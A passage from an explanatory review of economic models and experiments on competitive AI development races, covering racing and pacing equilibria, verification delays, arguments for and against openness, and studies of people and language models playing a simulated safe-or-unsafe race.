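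The paper centres on two patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both companies develop at top speed whatever happens. In the *pacing profile*, companies level at the threshold move forward together at speed g. If they are level and slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one is ahead, the follower goes at top speed, and the leader chooses whether to hold back for it or race on. Companies too far above the threshold race even in the pacing profile, because they would lose too much by waiting.

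Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on the hazard. Suppose a month of full-speed work raises a company's profit by 2% and lowers its rival's by 1%, safety advances at half the top speed, and the hazard above the threshold is constant.

| Monthly hazard above the threshold | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 0.5% to 1% | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
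| Above 1% | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

If both companies pace, each gives up half a month of progress every month. Since the rival gives up the same amount, each company loses only 0.5% of profit growth. When the hazard is below 0.5%, both are better off racing. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up half of the full 2%, or 1%, so it will do this only to avoid a hazard above 1%. When the hazard is between 0.5% and 1%, both companies would prefer to pace together, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race forever.

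In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, a figure similar to an average. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.1% and 0.2%.

The hazard in the top row is low only relative to the profits. At 0.4% a month, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 38%, and the companies still race. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

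In one of the paper's examples, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower has 0.10. If the leader keeps to the speed of safety, the follower catches up, so whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do next. Under the pacing profile, the leader slows down, and once the follower has caught up, both pace forever without any risk. Under the racing profile, the follower would keep racing after catching up, so slowing down would earn the leader about 1.5% less than racing immediately.

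In the model, once both companies are racing, the size of the lead does not affect the danger, because the leader is already at top speed and the hazard depends only on the leader's capability. This limits the model's use in assessing the argument for secrecy. Its companies choose only their speed, so a leader whose rival catches up cannot respond by cutting its tests short.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

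A company that paces has to know that its rival is pacing too. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see a capability only at deployment, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create risk. A company that secretly returns to top speed can race for L months before anyone notices, which gives it a lead of L × (1 − g). If the delay is six months and g is one half, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

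In the middle range of hazards, companies can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, but only if the delay L is short enough. With the numbers from the table and companies discounting future profits by 2% a month, pacing survives a delay of up to about seven months at a hazard of 0.55% a month, and up to about fourteen months at 0.6%. Pacing fails for any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by giving outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, a continuous view of their internal work.

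This seems to conflict with the one-shot result that developers who know each other's capabilities can be more dangerous than developers who do not. In a one-shot race, a leader that discovers a close rival can only respond by cutting safety, because there is no later round in which it could benefit from restraint. When the race continues, each company knows that its rival will see it speed up and respond, so it has less to gain from speeding up. The two results also concern somewhat different information, since the one-shot result is about knowing how capable a rival is and the other is about knowing whether the rival has recently sped up. In principle, an evaluator could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace while revealing little about how the company builds its models.

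More transparency does not always help, even in a lasting race. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that each choose when to stop development permanently. If each company immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point, where the extra profit from continuing no longer outweighs the risk of disaster. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both continue until disaster occurs.

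In an extension of the model, each company suspects the other of being a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster, and when it is high, two rational companies very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

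Detection is also useless if there is no time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of real capabilities. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion and the rest from its own research. If the leader halts, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, not six, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. With the same numbers, a follower that could copy nothing would need about 20 months. Secrecy would therefore gain the leader substantial time, though this assumes that a country could shut off diffusion completely.

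The twelve-month lead shrinks during a pause that both countries observe, even though the gap in capability stays the same and nobody publishes anything. Both countries' computing power keeps growing, so a country that broke the agreement could make the same progress faster. After 24 months of pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. A country therefore has to pay for closer monitoring to deter a breach, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up from the start.

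### How much of the pressure comes from rivalry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan uses the model of three laboratories from the previous section to estimate how much of the pressure to hurry comes from rivalry. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, which lowers the industry's total hazard. Gan measures the pressure by how large this reduction must be for a laboratory to accept one more month of delay, and calls the required reduction a *hurdle*.

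At an interest rate of 3% a year, a month's delay makes future profits worth 0.25% less, so discounting alone sets a hurdle of 0.25%. That would be the whole hurdle if the three laboratories had to move together. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. The industry's hazard would have to fall by three times as much, or 0.75%, before the delay was worth it to that laboratory. The delay also lowers its odds of winning the prize for commercial leadership, which adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle. In general, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is the sensitivity of the odds to a month's head start.

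| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Unpriced hazard | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5% | about 1% |
| Total hurdle per month of delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Share of excess risk that ends if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Share that ends if the contest goes second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The lower rows compare the race with the common rule described earlier. At 75%, ending the contest lowers the risk of catastrophe to 12%, and making each laboratory bear all the hazard it creates lowers it to 33%. Doing both lowers it to 6%, the same as under the common rule. Each change removes much of the risk by itself, so whichever is made first accounts for most of the reduction. This happens because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm responds more strongly to the prize, and the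 prize gives it more reason to take the harmful action.

Gan infers the 7.5 points as a remainder rather than measuring them. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose to put half their computing power into capability research. Discounting and unpriced hazard are small by construction, so the method attributes everything else to the contest. If laboratories move fast because they think the danger is modest, this overstates the contest's effect. Below a risk of about 12%, discounting and unpriced hazard would be enough to explain the assumed speed without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those figures are not specific to development at full speed.

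The figures also do not show the effect of losing a lead, because none of the three laboratories is ahead and each fixes its research share for the whole period, so none reacts to news about another. The figures do suggest that a longer lead could relieve less of the pressure when the technology is less dangerous.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves the hurdle at 8.3% and does not slow the race. Audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. But they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, which would bring the risk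 back up to 66%. This is a milder version of the effect in Stafford and colleagues' model, where safer technology tempts states to use more dangerous versions of it.

A voluntary promise to go slower would not do much better. If one laboratory almost stopped its capability research, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, whereas it would fall about four times as far if the same limit bound all three. This result assumes that laboratories set their speed only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company can reward the other's restraint by pacing and punish a breach by racing, the same kind of promise could hold without a government to enforce it.

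### What happens to safety during a pause

Each of these models assumes something about how much safer the technology becomes during a pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed, g per month, whether the companies race or pause. If they pause at a distance D above it, they are safe after D/g months. *Racing to Ruin* leaves out safety research. In its model, the danger comes only from developing the technology, so a company that stops can keep its existing systems forever without further risk. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states learn at a fixed rate while they wait, and in the basic version they eventually reach complete safety.

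Assuming that the threshold rises at a constant rate could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. If researchers need access to stronger models to find the failures that matter, the threshold would rise more slowly during a pause, and pacing would be harder to sustain than Fudenberg and Koh calculate. The threshold would rise faster if a pause freed staff and computing power for safety work. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that an agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9 if each country commits to additional safety research that the other can verify.

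In all of Gan's models, a year of safety research at the usual effort cuts the hazard of every later system to about 36% of what it would have been. Half of that learning needs no computing power of its own, so it continues as time passes. Gan derived the rate from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a regime of independent risk assessments and government caps would reduce a 75% risk of catastrophe to 40%. The rate is not based on data on safety research.

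Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how high this rate would have to be to guarantee safety. If nobody did any safety research, the most capable system in the scenario would exceed a monthly risk limit of close to 1% by a factor of about 57, so researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. Even with all of a laboratory's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. A laboratory with a year's lead would have time for this, but if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could both meet the risk limit and preserve the lead. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity.

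*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers the other extreme, in which safety research produces nothing. Delay then makes matters worse, because the laboratories would spend longer running dangerous systems without learning any more about them. So neither a racing laboratory nor one bound by a common rule would choose to slow down.

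## Arguments for publishing and for holding back

Developers can decide separately whether to publish a training method, a test score or a safety technique. When Bostrom analysed these decisions in 2017, he knew of no earlier academic work that addressed them directly.

### What a developer can share

Bostrom treats openness as several separate choices. A laboratory could publish its source code and hide its plans, or do the opposite, and the two choices would affect a race differently.

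| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Techniques spread faster, and outsiders can examine them | More developers reach the front, which tightens the end of the race | Good in the near term, potentially harmful near the end |
| Data | Much the same as for science and code | Loss of users' privacy | Often of little use to rivals, because many data sets suit only one product |
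| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Every developer can use them, and outsiders can improve them | They may reveal how to build more capable systems | Good if little else leaks out |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Values, goals and governance | Rivals and the public have more reason to trust the project | Little | Generally welcome |

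In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) considers papers and data safer to release than code, because other researchers often struggle to rebuild a system from a paper. She also suggests publishing the part of the code that defines a system's objective but not the part that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check what the developer is aiming for without being able to build the system. Separating the two is harder with today's language models, whose behaviour depends heavily on training data and human ratings.

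### How openness could make safety unaffordable

The danger that most concerns Bostrom arises late in a race to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. His argument has five steps:

1. Open science and source code give all developers the same algorithms, so only computing power and data still separate them.
2. More developers therefore get close to the front.
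3. Some safety work has to wait until the system is nearly finished, or makes the system slower or weaker.
4. With rivals close behind, a developer that does this work gives up its lead.
5. A large enough group of rivals will include at least one that goes ahead without adequate safeguards.

In his example, a developer needs six months to design, install and test a control mechanism after the rest of the AI works. If its lead is one month, doing the work means losing the race to a less careful team. A safety measure that reduces performance has the same effect. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without being overtaken.

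The argument depends heavily on the third step. If researchers can do five of the six months' work in advance on weaker systems, a one-month lead is enough. The first step depends on how unequal computing power is. A leader with five times its rivals' computing power might publish its algorithms and still be comfortably ahead.

Bostrom thinks early openness may do little harm, because information released many years before the final stage of AI development would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could publish at first and stop later. But if it can stop whenever it likes, others have little reason to trust its promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

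### What openness could protect

Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss. Bostrom suggests that people fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about abilities. If so, outside critics would improve safety work more than capability work. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on making one company's product more powerful. An exceptionally careful group could do worse if it let in less careful people, but Bostrom warns that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally careful.

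*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) supports part of the case for openness with a game-theoretic model in which hiding how a system works is generally worse for its security than inviting many people to examine it. This is a good reason to let outsiders inspect safeguards, but a weaker reason to publish a training method, because readers could use the method to build a powerful system of their own.

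Openness could also make it less likely that one group gains control of advanced AI, because secrecy favours large teams. Bostrom illustrates this with a formula that he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose a small team has a 10% chance of finding any one missing idea within some period, and a team ten times as large has a 65% chance. If the AI requires five ideas and nobody publishes, the large team is about 12,000 times as likely to find them all. If four are already public, it is only 6.5 times as likely to find the fifth. However, a small team that found the last idea might then keep the benefits for itself.

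Having more developers would not necessarily make AI easier to control. Open development makes it more likely that AI systems share the same code and therefore the same flaw, which could leave them less able to keep each other in check. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, the danger also grows with the number of groups that have it.

A credible promise to share the benefits of AI would also make the race safer by lowering enmity. Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans without receiving everything needed to copy it. He puts no numbers on the benefits or harms, so his preference is a judgment about which effects are probably larger.

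### Sharing what AI systems can do

Test results are a difficult case because they inform both rivals and governments. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) argues for publishing much more of this information. He wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR, but spoke only for himself. He wanted testers to share their tasks, results and detailed observations of *agents*, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. He also wanted them to share small improvements in agent design when they could not easily separate these from the results.

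Christiano's main argument is that people who underestimate AI prepare badly for it. A developer that thinks its model is harmless will spend too little on protecting it from thieves. One that wrongly believes its model cannot tell a test from real use may trust a worthless test. Governments also respond largely to what AI can visibly do. Christiano thinks a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He estimates that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from faster progress, but calls this a wild guess.

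He expects the harm to be fairly small because the people pushing AI forward fastest already have a good sense of what it can do. People outside the field learn the most from a published test result. Extra enthusiasm also speeds up research less when chips and trained researchers are already scarce.

Early warning could even make later progress less sudden. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano argued that if they spent only millions on agents, neglected improvements would build up into an *overhang*, and a modest investment could later produce a large jump. Drawing attention to agents early would use up some of these easy gains while models were still fairly weak.

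Christiano guesses that speeding up AI by one day in this way gives back half a day later on, and plausibly anywhere from zero to 0.9 days. The later time is worth more because researchers can study dangerous behaviour directly once systems are powerful enough to show it. If a later day is worth two present days, getting back half a day breaks even, getting back 0.9 days gains 0.8 of a present day, and getting back nothing loses the full day. For government policy, Christiano expects a later day to be worth much more than two present days, so he leans towards a gain.

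The calculation fails if the next jump in capability causes a catastrophe, since there would be no later time to gain. It also fails if early investment builds skills and tools that speed up everything afterwards. Christiano rejected this second objection, based on theory and the previous ten years of AI. The overhang argument has probably weakened since he wrote, because agents now attract heavy investment.

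He also thought progress on agents was unusually safe because people could read and check the steps an agent took. Some readers replied that companies would train agents on whole tasks, which could make their reasoning less readable. Companies have since done much more of this training, although leading models still write out a good deal of their reasoning. This change weakens his case for sharing agent designs, but not the case for publishing test results, which doesn't depend on agents' reasoning being readable.

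Another worry is that companies will compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing only the best result on each task, without saying which model achieved it. Governments would still learn what AI can do, and companies would have less to advertise.

The main disagreement is over whether rivals or governments react more strongly to the same news. Rivals can move staff to a promising project within days, while legislatures take months or years to act. But a rival already working full-time on AI may barely change its plans, and a government that did not know about the danger could change its plans a great deal. Christiano's ratio of five or ten to one is therefore much less certain than his claim that publishing has both effects.

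### Private capabilities, public alignment

A natural compromise is to publish safety work and keep capability work secret. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes this for governments that build advanced AI. Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect when a model is being deceptive. Keeping the method secret would make only American systems safer, while publishing it could make everyone's systems safer without giving up the country's lead in capability.

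The essay proposes public code for alignment methods, public tests and international inspections like those for nuclear materials. It accepts that state agencies would not do this voluntarily. An independent authority would have to decide which work counts as alignment.

That decision would often be difficult. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at following instructions and therefore a much more useful product. A rival that copied the method would get both benefits.

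*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* acknowledges this and places methods on a spectrum. Monitoring systems, tests and tools for studying a model's internal workings reveal relatively little about how to build a stronger one. For mixed methods such as RLHF, developers could remove the details that matter most for capability, or accept a small loss when they cannot. But removing details also makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce and check the work. The essay's claim that publishing alignment methods has no strategic downside cannot be right for a method that also improves the product.

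Even a pure safety technique can affect a race. If a published tool cuts everyone's testing from six months to four without missing anything, a rival can release its system two months earlier. The leader loses some of its lead, but it also needs less time for testing. In a worse case, modeled by Stafford and colleagues, a technology becomes safe enough to tempt states into using it while it is still dangerous. This is a reason to be cautious about partial improvements, but probably not to hide safety work in general, because a developer that is going to use a system anyway will do less harm with better safeguards.

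### What self-interested developers would do

A policy of openness or secrecy is easier to maintain if it suits the developers. *Openness norms in AGI development*, another LessWrong essay, applies two philosophers' models of science to this problem.

In Michael Strevens's model, research groups compete to make a discovery, and any of them might fail. Sharing information makes every group more likely to succeed. If it helps them all in the same way, it does not change which group is likely to come first when more than one would succeed, so they all gain by agreeing to share. The agreement breaks down if sharing helps one group much more than another. A leader in AI could expect to give away more than it received, and according to the essay, people who run successful groups tend to think they are ahead. An agreement to share only safety work is easier to reach because it should have little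 effect on who wins.

In Remco Heesen's model, scientists have no agreement to share results. A project has several stages, and a scientist who finishes one can publish it for credit or keep it secret to get a head start on the next. Scientists publish if each stage earns credit in proportion to its difficulty, or if early stages earn more than that.

Suppose two equally fast laboratories compete on a project with two equally difficult stages, the first worth 60 points and the second 40. A laboratory that publishes the first stage gets 60 points at once and has an even chance of winning the other 40, so it expects 80. If it keeps the result secret, it expects at most 75. If the stages are instead worth 10 and 90 points, publishing gives an expected 55 points and secrecy gives more than 70. *Openness norms in AGI development* argues that AI is more like the second case, because most of the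 profit comes at the end.

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, reach a similar conclusion about companies. In their model, a company that finds a useful intermediate technology can patent it and sell a licence to its rival, or keep it secret. Companies patent when the prize for winning is moderate. They hide the technology when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects a company that was already using it in secret. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage race in which no company discloses an intermediate success after a certain date. If AI follows these patterns, secrecy will increase as the stakes rise and the race nears its end, even if nobody is trying to make AI safer.

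Some companies still gain by publishing. Bostrom notes that talented researchers like to build a reputation and prefer employers that let them publish. A company may also give away software because it sells something that the software makes more valuable. A firm that rents out computing power, for example, could profit when more people run AI models. Copying a method takes time, so its inventor can keep a short lead after publishing it.

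*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a developer's decision to open its AI system to everyone. Opening the system brings the developer some progress from outside contributors, but its rivals also gain by using its work. Each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind. It therefore opens its system when its own gain is larger than the rise in the best rival's position.

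Mladenovic and colleagues expect weaker developers to be the first to open their models when everyone else's are closed, because opening can help them catch up. Suppose company A is at 100 points, B at 95 and C at 70. If C opens its model, it might gain 8 points from outside help and give the other two 2 points each. C is then 24 points behind the leader instead of 30, so it benefits from opening. If A opens its model, gains 5 points and gives B 8, its lead falls from 5 points to 2, so it keeps the model closed.

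A leader may also open its model if its closest rival has little to learn from it. Suppose that opening the model gains the leader, A, 5 points, its closest rival, B, 3 points, and a more distant developer, C, 20 points. A's lead over B grows from 5 points to 7, so A benefits from opening, but its lead over C shrinks from 30 points to 15. The decision protects A's position but brings another developer closer to the front, which is the second step of Bostrom's argument.

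Mladenovic and colleagues judge outcomes for society by the total progress of all developers. Their model can therefore show when openness speeds up AI, but not when it makes AI safer. If faster progress leaves less time for safety work, a policy that scores well by their measure could be harmful.

### The cost of hidden dead ends

Secrecy also hides failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two companies that start on the same risky line of research, which may lead to a valuable product or to nothing. Each company can switch to a safer line with a smaller reward. Successes are public, but neither company can see the other's failures or which line it is working on.

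A company that discovers a dead end switches projects quietly, because it gains when its rival keeps working in the wrong direction. The rival then spends money on a project that has already failed elsewhere. A company may also abandon a project that would have worked, because it has heard of no success for a long time and suspects that its rival has found a dead end. When this happens, the less productive company gives up first. Akcigit and Liu propose an organisation that collects payments from both companies and pays them to report dead ends promptly.

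Economists see this wasted effort as a loss, but in a dangerous race it could help if it slows capability research and gives safety researchers more time. The same secrecy does harm when companies hide failed safety methods. If one laboratory finds that a monitoring technique misses deceptive behaviour and doesn't tell its rivals, they could spend months developing the technique or rely on it in a system they release. This supports publishing failed safety work as well as successes, but it is a poor argument for publishing every failed attempt to make AI more capable.

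Requiring researchers to disclose every innovation is not always best, even for innovation. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) models researchers who benefit from one another's innovations. Under fairly natural conditions, they do better when they are free to discard innovations than when they must disclose them all.

### When one holder decides for everyone

Secrecy is fragile when several laboratories have the same result, because any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this kind of problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. Even if all the laboratories mean well, the one that most underestimates the danger decides whether the result is published.

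Suppose publishing a certain method would do more harm than good, but each laboratory that has the method runs an independent 10% risk of concluding otherwise and publishing it. With one laboratory, the chance of publication is 10%. With five it is 41%, and with ten it is 65%. If five laboratories agreed to publish only after a majority vote, the chance would fall below 1%.

A vote helps less if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same arguments. It also fails if one of them cares less about the danger and ignores the result. The curse can work the other way if every partner in a project has a veto over publication, because the most cautious partner then decides, and a useful warning may never be published.

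The unilateralist's curse is a reason to consult others before publishing, but it does not always favour secrecy. Christiano agreed that small groups should not act against the consensus view of a risk, but he believed most researchers concerned with AI safety supported sharing information about capabilities. He said he would become more sceptical of sharing if he learned that most people in a relevant community opposed it.

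### A result that rivals will soon find

Suppose a laboratory discovers a better training method and expects its closest rival to find it within three weeks, while other developers would need a year. Keeping the method secret would protect the laboratory's lead over its closest rival for only three weeks, which does little for a six-month programme of tests.

Secrecy could still keep the other developers a year behind, but only if the rival also stays silent after finding the method. If the rival publishes immediately, the laboratory can delay everyone by three weeks at most.

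Such near-simultaneous discoveries do happen. Christiano notes that people independently found chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, several times within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3. But laboratories can also use the expectation that someone else will publish as an excuse. If five laboratories each publish because they expect one of the others to do so, the method comes out even if none of them wanted to go first. A laboratory should therefore have some evidence about its rivals' work before relying on this argument.

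Even three weeks can be useful if the developer gives defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) considers a world where AI makes searching software for flaws almost free. Attackers then find a flaw whether or not anyone discloses it, so timing the disclosure carefully no longer protects anyone. The defenders' remaining advantage is access to the newest model while attackers still have the previous one. For a capability that will soon be common, a developer would probably do more good by giving defenders early access than by staying silent for the same three weeks.

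The case for publishing test results is strong here, because the capability is coming anyway and other people need time to prepare. The case for publishing the method is less clear. Holding it back for a few weeks would do little harm and might keep weaker developers further behind the leaders, but the developer should not plan its safety work on the assumption that the method will stay secret.

### A result that an announcement gives away

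Sometimes rivals mainly need to know that something works. Suppose a company thinks an approach has a 10% chance of success. The project would cost 20 and a success would be worth 100, so the company expects to lose 10 and stays out, earning nothing. Then another company announces that the approach works. If success is now certain, the project would make a profit of 80. Publishing the full method might cut the cost to 5 and raise the profit to 95. In this example, the announcement alone gives the company 80 of the 95 it would gain from full publication, so keeping the method secret withholds only the other 15.

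The news could also lead a rival to give up on finding a better technology and build with an older one. In Kim and Poggi's model, each company can search for a new technology or build the product with the old one. Suppose building with the old technology takes four years on average, while finding the new one takes two and building with it takes one more, so searching is the faster route. If a company learns that its rival already has the new technology, its chance of winning is only 17% if it keeps searching, but 20% if it builds at once with the old one. It therefore stops searching, even though it has learned from the announcement that the better technology exists.

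This is the hardest case for Christiano's position, because the sentence that warns the public is also the one that helps rivals most. Even if a company published only its best score, without its name, rivals would learn that the result is possible. Bostrom considers whether developers might direct disclosures to audiences that would use them well. A developer could tell a government agency and a few outside evaluators, who could begin to prepare before rivals knew.

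However, each additional person who knows about the breakthrough makes a leak more likely, and one sentence could be enough to reveal it. If 200 people know and each independently has a one in 500 chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that it becomes public in that year is 33%. A confidential warning may therefore gain months but probably not years.

Selling a product based on the result would reveal it as clearly as a paper would, so full secrecy works only while the developer keeps the system to itself. The developer may still use the system internally to speed up its own research. Outsiders who don't know the system exists can't check how the developer uses its lead.

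## Experiments with simulated races

The models in the earlier sections assume developers work out their best strategy and follow it. Experiments can show what people do when they face similar incentives and have two minutes to decide. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival companies racing to develop a technology.

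The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses, which they had published before collecting the data. These were that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would predict risky play. The claim in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers turned to after these null results, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

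### A race between two people

The researchers recruited players online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players in a pair simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more per round. It earned 2.4 units against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

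After the race ended, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of this was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser did not face this risk and kept the small payments from the rounds. Throughout the race, the players could see each other's moves, earnings and position.

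| Maximum risk | Expected units each if both always play Safe | Expected units each if both always play Unsafe | Share of moves that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher risks, a pair did far better if both stayed Safe, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The rules make restraint hard to sustain because, against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who makes that one move has a 7% chance of a setback and can expect about 103 units, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

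Players with the 10% maximum chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the two groups are hard to compare. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

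The rival's previous move better predicted what a player would do. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that would raise the chance of Unsafe from 50% to about 65%. The effect is weaker in the preregistered type of statistical model, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that model, the chance would rise only to about 57%, and the result falls just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.057).

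Being ahead predicted safer play, but the evidence is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han estimated two full versions of their main model, one of which accounts for each player's first move. The effect of being ahead is significant in that version (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Even where it is significant, the effect applies to rounds after both players chose Safe, where a one-step lead would lower the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 43%. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being ahead made them slightly more likely to choose it again.

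The effect of a player's position is hard to separate from temperament in this game, because the only way to get ahead is to choose Unsafe more often than the rival. Leaders therefore tend to be people who like choosing Unsafe, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. This overlap probably also explains why the effect of position looks stronger once the model includes the first move. To measure the effect properly, an experimenter would have to put players ahead or behind at random.

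The rules also give players who are behind a special reason to gamble. If they play Unsafe and still lose, the risk they have built up does not reduce their payoff.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the two-player race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They compared 60 players per model with 340 people from the human experiment.

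Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. They also reacted to risk in very different ways:

| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
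| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 showed the most clear-cut pattern, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds of every game with eleven common patterns, and found all eleven among the games people played. 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly Safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

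The models responded differently to falling behind. Pham and colleagues used only the two small OpenAI models in races with three to five players. In those races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time in any position. Adding players had no consistent effect on either model, though each combination of model, risk and number of players was tested in only ten races.

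A short description of the company's executive affected the models' choices far more than position in the race did. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. With the bolder descriptions, GPT-5-nano's response to position also reversed, and it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from the same problem as in the human data: a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in front.

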